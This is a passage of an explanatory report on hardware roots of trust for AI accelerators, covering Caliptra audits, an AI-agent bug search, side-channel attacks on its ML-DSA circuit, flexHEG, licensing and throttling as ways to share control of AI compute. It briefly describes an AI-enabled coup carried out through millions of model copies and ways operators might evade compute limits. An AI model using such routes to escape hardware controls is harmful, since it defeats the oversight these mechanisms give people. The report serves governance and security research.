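The consultants reported 26 issues, of which two were high severity, five medium, six low and 13 informational. One high-severity flaw was in the boot ROM. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip, and a malicious component could interfere with that circuit so that Caliptra verified a clean firmware image but ran a different one. The other high-severity flaw was in the code that creates identities for other parts of the chip. Adding one identity could change the key behind another, so an attestation might come with a certificate for the wrong key.

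By 13 October the Caliptra team had fixed 25 of the issues, and NCC Group had checked the fixes. The team accepted the risk from the remaining one, which was informational. NCC Group also recommended that Caliptra stop sharing the hashing circuit. In version 2.0 only Caliptra can use it, according to CHIPS Alliance.

The consultants praised the choice of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and found only one minor flaw of that type. However, they did not have time to review all of the hundreds of sections of firmware that switch off some of Rust's checks. They were less impressed by the defences against glitching, the use of power dips to make a processor skip an instruction. Programmers had to add these defences to each function by hand, which Kisliakov and colleagues compared to "playing whack-a-mole". They recommended sensors in the hardware instead.

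This audit came before the subsystem, the post-quantum engine and drive encryption, so it is now mostly of historical interest. IOActive (2026), another security firm, describes its assessment of Caliptra as ongoing.

### AI agents search three open projects

In November 2026 MacDonald and colleagues published the results of a much broader search. They used a system of AI agents called MJOLNIR to search Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project for the separate security chips that check a server's other components.

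Roots of trust are difficult for general-purpose bug finders. Many flaws cause no crash because the code runs as written but accepts a command from a component it should not trust. Some safeguards also look like mistakes. For example, OpenTitan stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. The two values differ in eight bits, so a glitch that flips one bit cannot turn one into the other.

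MJOLNIR therefore gives its agents a threat model for each project, a document of at most 90 lines on what the project protects and whom it trusts. The search then has five steps:

1. One agent surveys the project and summarises its design, including any safeguards that look like bugs.
2. Other agents each examine one source file and report possible flaws.
3. An agent merges duplicates.
4. A sceptical reviewer agent rejects findings that the code does not support.
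5. An agent tries to write a test that triggers each remaining flaw in the project's own test system, without changing the code under test. The reviewer then checks the test.

The six targets contained about 72,000 lines of code. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown bugs that affect security.

| Target | Lines of code | Confirmed new findings |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 12,500 | 37 |
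| Caliptra MCU boot ROM and protocols | 12,800 | 9 |
| Caliptra code for identities of other components | 14,300 | 0 |
| OpenTitan early firmware | 1,300 | 3 |
| OpenTitan top-level circuit design | 23,500 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT services | 7,800 | 10 |

There are probably fewer than 64 distinct bugs. The 37 findings in the first row come from nine runs with three AI models, and a bug found in several runs counts each time. The other targets had one run each.

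### How accurate was MJOLNIR?

Three Caliptra maintainers from two organisations judged findings about the runtime firmware without knowing which model or method produced them. Precision is the share of these findings that were real bugs.

| Model | Findings judged | Real bugs | Precision | Known bugs found | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 (all) | 24 | 100% | 10 of 34 | $180 |
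| Gemini 4 Argon | 12 (a sample) | 10 | 83% | 17 of 34 | $31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 (all) | 3 | 100% | Not tested | $8 |

Single agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash without the rest of the system had a precision of 67% to 79%.

MacDonald and colleagues used 34 known bugs to test how much MJOLNIR misses. They gave the agents older code from Caliptra's core firmware, from before the bugs were fixed. Maintainers fixed them between April and October 2026, after the training data for both Gemini models ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes. The best single agent found 7 of the bugs with Flash and 12 with Argon.

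Fifteen of the 34 findings involved missing permission checks, weak authentication, faulty signature checks, or data that could change after it was checked but before it was used. Five were serious enough for a public advisory. In one of these, the firmware did not properly ensure that permission to open the debug port worked on only one device.

With Flash, MJOLNIR's agents found 18 of the known bugs, but its reviewer wrongly dismissed eight of them. Argon kept more of its findings, so it reported more of the known bugs but with lower precision.

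The precision figures also depend on what counts as a bug. Two or more maintainers judged 56 of the findings and agreed only 51% of the time, no better than chance. One maintainer rejected many findings about missing safeguards that an attacker could not exploit alone. MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disputes themselves and counted 20 as real bugs. Without the disputed findings, Flash's precision would still be 100%, but based on 18 findings instead of 24.

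Repeated runs gave different results. Five runs with Flash reported 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one run and 5 in exactly two. Ecologists use counts like these to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Their usual formula gives:

25 + (4 ÷ 5) × 16² ÷ (2 × 5) ≈ 45

The same tool and model might eventually report about 20 more issues in this part of Caliptra. The estimate is rough, because the researchers matched issues between runs by their location in the code, and maintainers judged the findings from only three of the five runs.

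Four of the five authors did the work at Google, which helped found both Caliptra and OpenTitan, and one gives Caliptra as his affiliation. These ties gave them access to expert judges but also meant that people close to the projects designed the test, judged the findings and settled the disputes. Most of the tests ran on simulated hardware, and none showed an attack on a manufactured chip.

The projects already use the tool in their daily work. It has checked more than 800 proposed code changes in three repositories over four months.

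### Flaws that nobody can patch

The factory forms circuits, like boot ROM, as physical patterns of transistors and wires, so correcting a flaw in either means making new chips.

At least ten of the 34 known Caliptra bugs involved boot ROM code, judging by the list MacDonald and colleagues published. A chip made with a flawed version of the ROM would keep those flaws permanently, although the list does not show whether any such chip exists. Later firmware can sometimes work around a ROM flaw, but only if an attacker cannot exploit the flaw before that firmware starts.

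Two well-known flaws were in closed designs. In 2019 researchers revealed a boot ROM flaw in many Apple devices that let someone with physical access run their own code. A similar flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch, became public in 2018. Only consoles made later received the fix. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use a different root of trust.

### Does Caliptra's post-quantum engine leak its keys?

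A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes. An attacker who measures it thousands of times may be able to work out a secret key, even if the mathematics behind the key is sound. This is called a side-channel attack, and it usually requires physical access.

Adams Bridge is the circuit that computes Caliptra's ML-DSA signatures. In January 2025, Merve Karabulut and Reza Azarderakhsh of Florida Atlantic University published the first side-channel attack on it in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*. They loaded the public design into a programmable chip and measured its power consumption while it signed messages. They reported recovering parts of the secret key from 10,000 measurements, while comparable attacks on other hardware had needed at least 66,000.

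The attack threatens the device's identity because an attacker with the complete key could sign false certificates. However, version 2 of Caliptra also signs its certificates with ECDSA, so a verifier that checked both signatures would still reject a forgery. The attack does not help anyone forge firmware, because the chip checks firmware with public keys and does not contain a vendor signing key.

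The researchers attacked an early version that had no side-channel protection and whose documentation claimed none. Later versions use masking, which splits a secret into random parts. For example, a circuit that keeps only the last two digits of a sum might store the secret 42 as 17 and 25 the first time and as 88 and 54 the next. Each part alone is random, so the power used to process it reveals nothing about 42.

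Masking takes six times the area and makes signing take 37% longer, according to Mojtaba Bisheh-Niasar and Emre Karabulut, two of the circuit's designers at Microsoft. They therefore masked only the multiplication that the attack had targeted and the first stage of the calculation after it. The later stages use shuffling, which varies the order of the operations.

To check for leaks, engineers compare the power used for a fixed input with the power used for random ones:

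t = (difference between the two averages) ÷ (standard error of that difference)

Evaluators treat a t-value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a sign of side-channel leakage. In Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut's *Adam’s Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, the t-values stayed within these limits over a million measurements. Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues (2026) repeated the claim for the circuit's "critical datapaths" in *Adams Bridge Accelerator*.

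In *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, Saarinen (2025) simulated a whole signing operation on the partly masked version and reached a different result. The strongest leak, with a value of 185, occurred before the masking starts, when the circuit unpacks the secret key. This leak doesn't contradict the designers' results, because they reported tests only on the parts they had protected. But Saarinen also saw leakage inside the masked parts, which is harder to reconcile with their results.

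Saarinen did not recover a key, and noted that the circuit may be fairly safe in practice because it processes many bits at once. A simulation also lacks the electrical noise that makes real measurements harder.

The talk also described a problem in signature checking. For one type of malformed signature, the circuit returned a result that firmware could mistake for success unless it made an extra check. Caliptra's security team agreed to document this, and developers had already added the check to the firmware. Saarinen considered the new check vulnerable to glitching but had no finished chip to test. Nobody can update the Adams Bridge circuit after manufacture, so any fix for existing chips has to come from the surrounding firmware.

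Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, also criticised the partial masking. They found that shuffling allows only 64 orders for each stage, compared with about 2²⁹⁶ if the order were fully random. Their findings need caution because they rely on simulation, no key was recovered from a real device, and the paper's third version withdraws or corrects dozens of earlier statements. The earlier versions reported that a masked part of the circuit passed the leakage test. The third reports that it fails, but that measurement also covered an unmasked stage.

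More complete protection may be practical. lowRISC, which hosts the OpenTitan project, says OpenTitan's ML-DSA design keeps secret values masked throughout all computations. In *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA*, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2026) proposed a masked version of one resource-intensive step in Caliptra that is 12 times faster and uses 87% less of a programmable chip's logic. Azarderakhsh also works for PQSecure Technologies, a cryptography company.

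### The record for closed designs

Outsiders can also find flaws in closed designs, as the Apple and Nintendo cases show, but it can take a long time. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* describes a flaw in AMD processors that dated back to 2006 and has a 2023 advisory number. An attacker who already controlled the operating system could use the flaw to reach a more privileged mode beneath that system, and malware could then survive a reinstallation. Intel is AMD's main competitor, so its choice of examples is not neutral.

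Nvidia publishes bulletins about flaws it has fixed, but not the source code of its data-centre GPUs' firmware, so outsiders cannot run a search like MJOLNIR's on that code. Nvidia does not appear to have published a full audit of the FSP, the processor that starts these GPUs.

The cloud companies' own systems are not much easier to judge. For example, NCC Group's review of Nitro covered the design but not the code.

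### Why bug counts do not settle which is safer

The number of known flaws in a design depends on how hard people looked, and nobody knows how many remain. Suppose an open design has 40 flaws and reviewers find 20, while a closed design has 100 and reviewers find 5. The open design has four times as many known flaws, but once the vendors have fixed the known flaws in both, it has 20 left and the closed design has 95. Different numbers could just as easily favour the closed design.

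Vulnerability counts also depend on who judges the findings. The maintainers who judged MJOLNIR's findings could not agree on half of them, and two companies with different standards for issuing an advisory would differ even more. Intel (2026) advertises that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did between 2023 and 2025. AMD's firmware might be less secure, but AMD might also search harder or disclose more.

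Attackers can read open code too. When a project publishes a fix, anyone who compares the two versions may be able to find the flaw before data centres have tested and installed the update. AI makes searching for flaws cheaper for everyone. A MJOLNIR run on Caliptra's runtime firmware, for example, cost at most about $180. Secrecy gives closed firmware some protection, but probably less than it used to. MacDonald and colleagues list several AI systems that search for flaws in the compiled firmware of household and office devices without needing the source code.

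A common design adds the risk that one flaw will affect many companies at once. If AMD, Google and Microsoft all used the same Caliptra boot ROM, a data centre could not escape a flaw in it by switching between their chips. Saarinen wrote in the abstract for the 2025 talk that Caliptra 1.0 was already in commercial data-centre chips and that some prominent companies planned to use the new version widely.

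A single-vendor design can be just as uniform as a shared open one. A flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's FSP could affect a whole generation of its GPUs, which is probably more accelerators than contain Caliptra today. With a shared open design, several companies can at least fund the search for flaws and use the same fix. Two independent roots of trust in one server, such as Titan on the circuit board and Caliptra in the processor, might protect best against a common flaw.

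### How the SAFE audit programme works

NCC Group's audit of Caliptra was part of the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (SAFE), which the Open Compute Project launched in 2023 with Microsoft and Google. Before that, a data-centre company might commission its own audit of a supplier's product, and other buyers could not see the result. Microsoft says SAFE was meant to give everyone the same independent assurance. SAFE also works for closed firmware, because the vendor can show its code to the reviewer in private. AMD's MI300X accelerator was one of the first products with a published SAFE report.

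1. The vendor chooses a reviewer from an approved list, and they agree on a threat model and a scope.
2. The reviewer examines the product and reports any flaws to the vendor.
3. The vendor fixes what it can, and the reviewer tests the fixes.
4. The reviewer signs a short report that identifies the firmware by its hash and scores each remaining finding.
5. The vendor decides whether to publish the report.

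SAFE reviews don't give products a pass or fail, according to NCC Group's guide to the process. A SAFE report is evidence that a qualified firm examined a product in a standard way, but a buyer still has to read the findings. The vendor can delay publication until it has fixed the flaws, or withhold the report altogether, according to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, so the published reports may not be typical.

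A verifier can compare the hash in the report with the measurement in a device's attestation. If they match, the device started with the firmware that the reviewer examined.

The people who run SAFE are not entirely independent of Caliptra. The Open Compute Project lists two people from Google and Microsoft's Bryan Kelly, who helped launch Caliptra, as SAFE's team. NCC Group also helped write SAFE's testing methods. These ties do not invalidate the findings, but governments or companies that distrusted one another would probably want to choose a reviewer together.

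SAFE had no list of features that a secure device should have until January 2026, when the Open Compute Project added one with a set of requirements for each type of device, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

### Does the chip match the source code?

All of this work on Caliptra examined source code, simulations or programmable chips. A company that buys a finished accelerator also needs to know that the chip's circuits match the public design.

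The buyer can check firmware by compiling the source and comparing hashes, but circuits are harder to check. The chipmaker first adapts the public design to its own chip, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes Caliptra as "customizable by integrators". Software then turns the design into logic gates, engineers arrange the gates and wires, and a factory makes the chip. Somebody could add a back door at any of these stages without changing the public code.

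Attestation cannot rule out an altered circuit, because the chip's own circuits produce the report. An altered chip could record the correct firmware hashes, sign them with a genuine key and still leak that key to someone who knew how to trigger the leak. The vendor's certificate shows only that the vendor vouches for the chip. Caliptra's trademark rules require chipmakers to leave the main blocks unchanged, but someone still has to check that they comply.

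The most direct check is to strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer under an electron microscope and compare the images with the intended layout. This destroys the chip, but a factory normally prints every chip of a given version from the same set of patterns, so a few random samples could provide evidence about the rest. The check also requires layout files that chipmakers normally keep secret, and inspectors would have to confirm that the layout matches the public code.

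## Do open, multi-vendor roots of trust make shared control easier?

An open root of trust makes it easier for rivals to check what code a chip has booted, and Caliptra's second signature gives them a way to block new firmware. Neither feature lets an outside party stop a workload. Shared control also depends on who holds the keys, and one company can hold all of them even when the chip's design is open.

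The argument for open designs has four premises:

1. Rivals can inspect the design for themselves.
2. One attestation format works across chips from different vendors.
3. The hardware already checks a second organisation's signature.
4. No single company can change the standard alone.

If all four premises hold, parties that distrust one another should find it easier to share control over Caliptra chips than over Nvidia's GPUs. Each premise is at least partly true, but most cover less than they seem to.

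### Can rivals inspect the design?

Caliptra's code is public, so the Chinese or French government can read it, compile the firmware and search it for flaws without anyone's permission. Nvidia could show its closed firmware to a reviewer in private, as the SAFE audit programme allows, but Nvidia would choose the reviewer and could refuse a review.

However, rivals can inspect only a small part of the chip this way. CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra's scope as "deliberately minimalistic". An accelerator's main firmware, where a chipmaker would probably put a licence check, is outside Caliptra and can stay secret. Inspectors would also need physical samples to confirm that the finished chip matches the public code.

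A rival could therefore trust Caliptra's record of which firmware started, but might still not know what that firmware does. Nvidia's attestation has the same limitation, and the part of Nvidia's chip that makes the record is also closed.

### Does one attestation format help?

Caliptra chips from AMD, Google and Microsoft would all have the same chain of four identities. CHIPS Alliance also provides attestation software based on SPDM, an industry standard for messages between devices. An inspector could use one program to read reports from every vendor's chips.

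Even if the reports were uniform, the inspector would still need each vendor's root certificate and a list of approved measurements for each chip's own firmware. If three vendors each updated ten pieces of firmware every month, the inspector would have to approve 360 new hashes a year.

Vendors can share a common report format without an open root of trust. Closed chips can use SPDM too, so a regulator could require standard reports from every vendor without requiring Caliptra. Tenants can already attest Nvidia's closed GPUs.

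### How much is the second signature worth?

Easier shared control is the best reason to prefer Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance specification calls for "dual signature verification of equal imposition", so neither the vendor's signature nor the owner's can replace the other. An outside body that wanted some control over Nvidia's GPU firmware would have to persuade Nvidia to build a new check. With Caliptra, that body could hold the owner's key, or several organisations could hold it jointly through threshold signing.

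The second signature only blocks new firmware, though, and the old firmware keeps running. It covers the accelerator's main firmware only if the chipmaker uses subsystem mode and wires it properly.

### Who can change the standard?

Three of the four companies on Caliptra's technical committee have to approve a major change, so no single company can weaken future versions. But a company could still build a weaker chip that follows the specification, by using passive mode or holding both signing keys.

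CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Documentation* lists an audit process for companies that use the Caliptra trademark. The audit might catch a chipmaker that altered the main hardware blocks, but probably not one that used unaltered blocks in a way that gave outsiders no control.

### The case against

The companies that write the standard also design AI chips, and Google and Microsoft run large fleets of them. CHIPS Alliance names eight other companies in the Caliptra community, including Marvell, ASPEED and Nuvoton. All eight make chips, firmware or design tools or provide related engineering. The list includes no governments or public-interest groups. Caliptra's many vendors have similar interests, and all four committee members are headquartered in the United States.

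Cloud companies' own accelerators are a bigger problem, because one company can hold both of Caliptra's keys. When a cloud company rents out an Nvidia GPU, Nvidia signs the firmware and the cloud company decides what to install and run. Microsoft might do both for its own accelerator with Caliptra. In this respect, a closed chip from an outside vendor could divide control more than a cloud company's own open chip.

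A dominant vendor may also be easier to regulate. O'Gara and colleagues list Nvidia's position in chip design among the bottlenecks that make hardware a promising target for AI policy. A government might need only one order to Nvidia and one firmware release to add a new check to a large share of the world's AI chips. With Caliptra, it would have to deal with every chipmaker and every owner, and any of them could refuse.

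But this argument is about how easy the chips are to control, and that control might not be shared. Suppose Nvidia released firmware that ran large jobs only with the approval of three governments. Nvidia could later sign a replacement without that rule, and its current GPUs would accept it. A dominant vendor could end an arrangement as quickly as it set one up. That might be acceptable for a short emergency pause, but rivals who wanted a lasting agreement would need a second key that the vendor could not override.

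### The flexHEG proposal

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security system that would monitor an accelerator while it works. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* is the first report in a three-part study commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency.

The system has two main parts. The **guarantee processor** sits between the accelerator and the rest of the data centre, where it can read the instructions and data going in and out and check them against a set of rules. The **secure enclosure** surrounds both chips and detects attempts to open it.

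If someone breaks in, the enclosure can erase the chips' keys or destroy the accelerator. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest several ways to destroy it, including a voltage surge and a small charge of nanothermite, which burns intensely. They think a determined state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they could not estimate the cost per device.

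Suppose the rules limit how many operations a company can use to train one model. Each guarantee processor counts its own accelerator's operations and attaches a log to any data it sends. The log needs a separate total for each accelerator, as this example shows:

- Accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B.
- B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back to A.
- With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000.
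- With separate totals, the log reads 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct answer of 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log covering a million accelerators would take up only about 30 megabytes. A company might still cheat by stopping at the limit, then reloading the half-trained model as if it were new data. Auditors could inspect incoming data, or the hardware could reject large files until they were several months old. With a three-month delay, a company would need more than two years to reach ten times the limit through ten separate runs.

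### How several states would approve an update

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third report in the study, sets out a simple version of the approval process:

1. A small group of approvers, probably major states, agrees on new firmware, and all of them sign it.
2. The firmware has an expiry date, perhaps three months away.
3. An accelerator whose firmware has expired locks until its owner installs a newer version.
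4. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a majority can extend the current one.

Caliptra lets an owner keep old firmware forever, and firmware expiry prevents this. The option to extend the expiry date prevents one state from shutting down everyone's accelerators by refusing to sign. But if there were three approvers, two could still refuse together and make demands of the third.

An approver could also sign stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old version for its own data centres. The report suggests checking versions through attestation, or keeping each approver's signing key in a device that cannot approve two conflicting versions.

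Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to build flexHEG into leading accelerators. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A version for existing accelerators might be ready in two to four years if it proved easy to fit. They expect a major outside effort to develop this version to cost $10 million to $100 million.

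### How Caliptra compares with flexHEG

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for flexHEG. The table compares Caliptra with those that matter most for shared control, along with two features of the update process.

| What flexHEG needs | What Caliptra provides |
|---|---|
| Access to the accelerator's workload | None; it receives measurements of firmware |
| Power to control the accelerator's use | Can hold back unapproved firmware in subsystem mode, but cannot stop a job |
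| Accurate timekeeping | Its boot ROM does not check dates against a clock |
| A processor that can run many kinds of check | A small processor for security tasks |
| Defences against physical attack | Some in the design, but the chipmaker provides the rest |
| Protected communication between accelerators | Keys and cryptographic circuits, but no system for linking accelerators |
| Updates that need several stakeholders' approval | Two signatures, vendor and owner |
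| Firmware that expires | None; old signatures remain valid |
| Protection against reinstalling old versions | Yes, if the company raises the minimum version |
| A design that outsiders can check for back doors | Yes, but finished chips need separate inspection |
| Compatibility with different accelerators | Yes |

The most important difference is in the first two rows. Caliptra checks which firmware starts, but it does not meter or stop the work that follows. Once an accelerator is running approved firmware, its operator can train any model for any length of time without changing Caliptra's measurements.

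Caliptra could still be part of a flexHEG. The first report in the study recommends extending Caliptra or OpenTitan to make an open-source guarantee processor. But Petrie and Aarne want this processor to be able to repeat samples of the accelerator's work. Ideally, it would match one of the 192 main processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which is far beyond what Caliptra's own processor can do, so Caliptra might be more useful as the root of trust for a larger guarantee processor.

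### How ready are these mechanisms?

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-point scale. The table shows the ratings most relevant to shared control.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies refusing service; physical inspections; export controls |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers; location checks in software; attestation with current commercial hardware |
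| Requires research and development | Metering on the chip; flexHEG; off-switches; licences that the hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties |

These ratings are discouraging for shared control. The enforcement tools available now leave the decision with a cloud company or a single government. The mechanism designed to share power over training runs is speculative, and Ansari found no prototype of it. Its designers would also have to decide what happens when one party does not respond.

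Some obstacles are political. Ansari considers remote disabling technically a research and development problem but politically speculative, because countries that import chips would object to a foreign-controlled off switch.

The ratings come from one researcher's reading of published work, so chipmakers or governments may have made more progress in private. Ansari also argues that the hardware does not have to be unbreakable, but that cheating should cost companies more than complying, and that a state that tampers with its chips should leave evidence for inspectors to find.

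### Who holds each power today?

The next table collects what the four companies have disclosed. Its last column covers stopping someone else's workload, since tenants can always stop their own.

| Accelerator | Who can approve firmware | Who can verify it | Who can stop a workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Probably Google | Google and reviewers it admits; customers' access is limited or unclear | Google |
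| AWS Trainium | Probably AWS | AWS; customers can check their own virtual machine but not Trainium's firmware | AWS; in an AI Factory, the customer can also cut the power |
| Microsoft Maia | Probably Microsoft | Microsoft; no outside route disclosed | Microsoft |
| Nvidia GPU in a cloud | Nvidia; the cloud company chooses which release to install | The tenant, cloud company or an outside verifier, using Nvidia's certificates and measurements | The cloud company |

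The first row applies to TPUs in Google's own data centres. Meta can presumably stop workloads on the TPUs in its own buildings.

Only the Nvidia row involves two independent companies as a matter of course. How much that matters depends on who is misusing the hardware.

### A rogue administrator

Suppose an administrator at a cloud company wants to put altered firmware on an accelerator and copy a customer's model.

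The administrator would have trouble at most of these companies. Google requires a second person's approval for access to customer data, AWS says its staff cannot log in to a Nitro host, and Nvidia's GPUs reject firmware that Nvidia has not signed. Microsoft has similar protections for its servers but has not described how Maia would respond. An open root of trust would add little here beyond letting outsiders examine some of the protections.

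An administrator with permission to stop machines could still interrupt customers' work, within limits such as AWS's quotas.

### A chief executive who orders new firmware signed

At Google, AWS or Microsoft, only employees refusing to carry out the order could stop it. Caliptra would not change this if the same company held both keys.

A cloud company's chief executive could not get altered firmware for an Nvidia GPU signed without Nvidia's help. Nvidia's chief executive could order the signature, but would need the cloud company to install the firmware. The cloud company might install it without knowing it had been altered, because the code is closed.

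An AMD chip with Caliptra would be a modest improvement, because the chip itself would block any new Caliptra firmware that the cloud company refused to sign.

However, a chief executive might be able to carry out the AI-enabled coup that Forethought describes using ordinary, approved firmware, because the danger comes from what millions of copies of a model do. Preventing it would require control over workloads, and none of these chips is known to let anyone outside the companies that own and operate them share that control.

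### A government that compels the company

A government might order a company to sign firmware that copies customers' data. At Google, AWS or Microsoft, one order could reach everyone whose approval the hardware requires. Nvidia's GPUs might require two orders, one to Nvidia and one to the cloud company. An AMD chip with Caliptra would also require two. But the US government could send both orders, since AMD, Nvidia and the largest American cloud companies are all under its jurisdiction.

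An independent key holder would therefore need to be in another country, where the same order would not apply. A verifier abroad might also notice an unfamiliar measurement and stop sending data, if the company still let it check the machine.

Some orders are legitimate, such as one a court might give a cloud company to stop a customer's cyberattack. Google could do this quickly by revoking the machines' credentials. If stopping a workload required the consent of several countries, the attack would last longer. The parties could instead require more approvals to start a risky job than to halt it. *Resourced Authority* proposes a similar rule, under which an AI agent needs a wide margin of public support to start and is stopped once its support falls below a narrower margin.

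### Small changes that would give an outsider a veto

A veto is useful only if the operator cannot get around it by reinstalling old firmware, opening the debug port or moving the work to uncontrolled chips. Some of the simplest changes cover only one model or only new firmware.

An outside body could keep the key to a model's encrypted weights and release it only to accelerators whose attestation it had checked. The accelerators would need the key again after each restart. Nvidia's current GPUs can support this, so it requires no new chips. The arrangement would work when one company runs another's model, but it would not stop a developer that had kept an unencrypted copy.

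**Adding a third firmware signature.** If an outside body took over Caliptra's owner key, the company that bought the chip would lose its veto over firmware. A new boot ROM could avoid this by checking three signatures, but it would also have to protect the third key from replacement.

OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* requires the chip's creator or current owner to endorse a new owner's keys. A Caliptra chip could similarly require the outside body's endorsement before anyone changed its key. The body could then block new firmware, but not a workload running on the old version.

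### Offline licensing

With offline licensing, an accelerator works only while it has a valid licence. A typical scheme would work like this:

1. The accelerator provides its identifier and a fresh random number.
2. The licensing body signs a licence that contains both, along with an allowance of time or computation.
3. Someone delivers the licence, which does not require an internet connection.
4. The accelerator checks the signature and counts down the allowance as it works.
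5. When the allowance runs out, the accelerator stops or slows down until it gets another licence.

Ansari describes a design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across an accelerator. Each block checks the licence separately and controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. A block takes up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small would have room for good defences against voltage glitches and power measurements. In another design, from the research organisation RAND, a GPU without a licence falls back to 1% of its normal performance.

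The length of each licence determines how quickly a veto takes effect. If accelerators receive 30-day licences and the body withdraws its consent on day 10, they can keep working for another 20 days. Weekly licences would reduce the longest delay to seven days, but a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would then need 5.2 million licences a year.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence could also specify the oldest firmware version the accelerator may use. This would block old releases that lack a newly agreed restriction. The accelerator would need a reliable clock, because if it only counted its own working cycles, an operator could leave it idle and save the licence's allowance for later.

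A company could put the licence check in firmware, which would be faster and cheaper than changing the chip. But anyone who could sign new firmware without anyone else's approval could remove the check.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A complete shutdown can harm users who have done nothing wrong, such as a hospital using the same accelerators. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) simulates a gentler option on a model of Nvidia's A100 GPU, restricting parts of the chip's memory system, such as the size and speed of a cache that all its processing units share.

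Cutting one of these resources to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%. The added circuits needed fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, which store one bit each, and took effect in less than a millisecond. A smaller cache slowed a language model in processing the prompt, while a longer cache delay slowed it in generating the answer.

Ma and colleagues leave open what should trigger the slowdown. It could be a detector on the chip or a signal from an outside authority, which the chip would have to verify cryptographically. Even with the slowdown at full strength, 100,000 accelerators that lost 80% of their performance could still do the work of 20,000.

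### What each veto would cost

| Change | Main costs | Main abuse risks |
|---|---|---|
| Outside body holds a model's decryption key | Restarts depend on the body; every accelerator must support attestation | The body could cut off a lawful service or demand concessions |
| Third firmware signature | New chips; staff who can review urgent fixes at any hour | The body could block security fixes or demand a back door in return for its signature |
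| Offline licences | Metering, a secure clock and protection against tampering; constant renewals | A licensor or a thief with its key could shut down lawful users |
| Slowing the chip | New circuits and a protected trigger | The controller could quietly slow a rival's chips |

Splitting the relevant key among several parties would reduce the risk that one of them abuses it, but would make deadlock more likely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a permanent minimum right to compute, under which small clusters could run anything even if the approvers stopped cooperating. But Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could fix a security flaw in this fallback version without the users' cooperation.

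### Would verification be enough?

States might not need a hardware veto if they could detect violations quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares an agreement that chips enforce with one that chips only help to verify, and finds that the second would probably be more stable.

If an agreement relies on verification, one side can abandon its own restrictions as soon as it discovers that the other has cheated. But if the chips enforce the agreement, a state that secretly learns to bypass the rules could gain a long lead while its rivals' chips remain restricted. It could even refuse to sign the update that would lift those restrictions.

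The report includes a simple model of this choice. It gives keeping the agreement a value of 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. The value of cheating first is then:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning

Suppose a state values winning at 1.5 and estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe in an open race. If slow detection gives the first cheater a 75% chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.95 × 0.75 ≈ 1.07, slightly more than keeping the agreement. If faster detection cuts that chance to 60%, cheating is worth about 0.86, less than keeping the agreement. Real governments have more than two options and do not know these numbers, but the example shows why the speed of detection matters.

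Caliptra could help rivals detect violations of the agreement by giving them a common record they can check. But its attestations would not reveal a state's forbidden training run if the chips were running approved firmware. The other side would also need metering, inspections or some other evidence of what the chips were computing.
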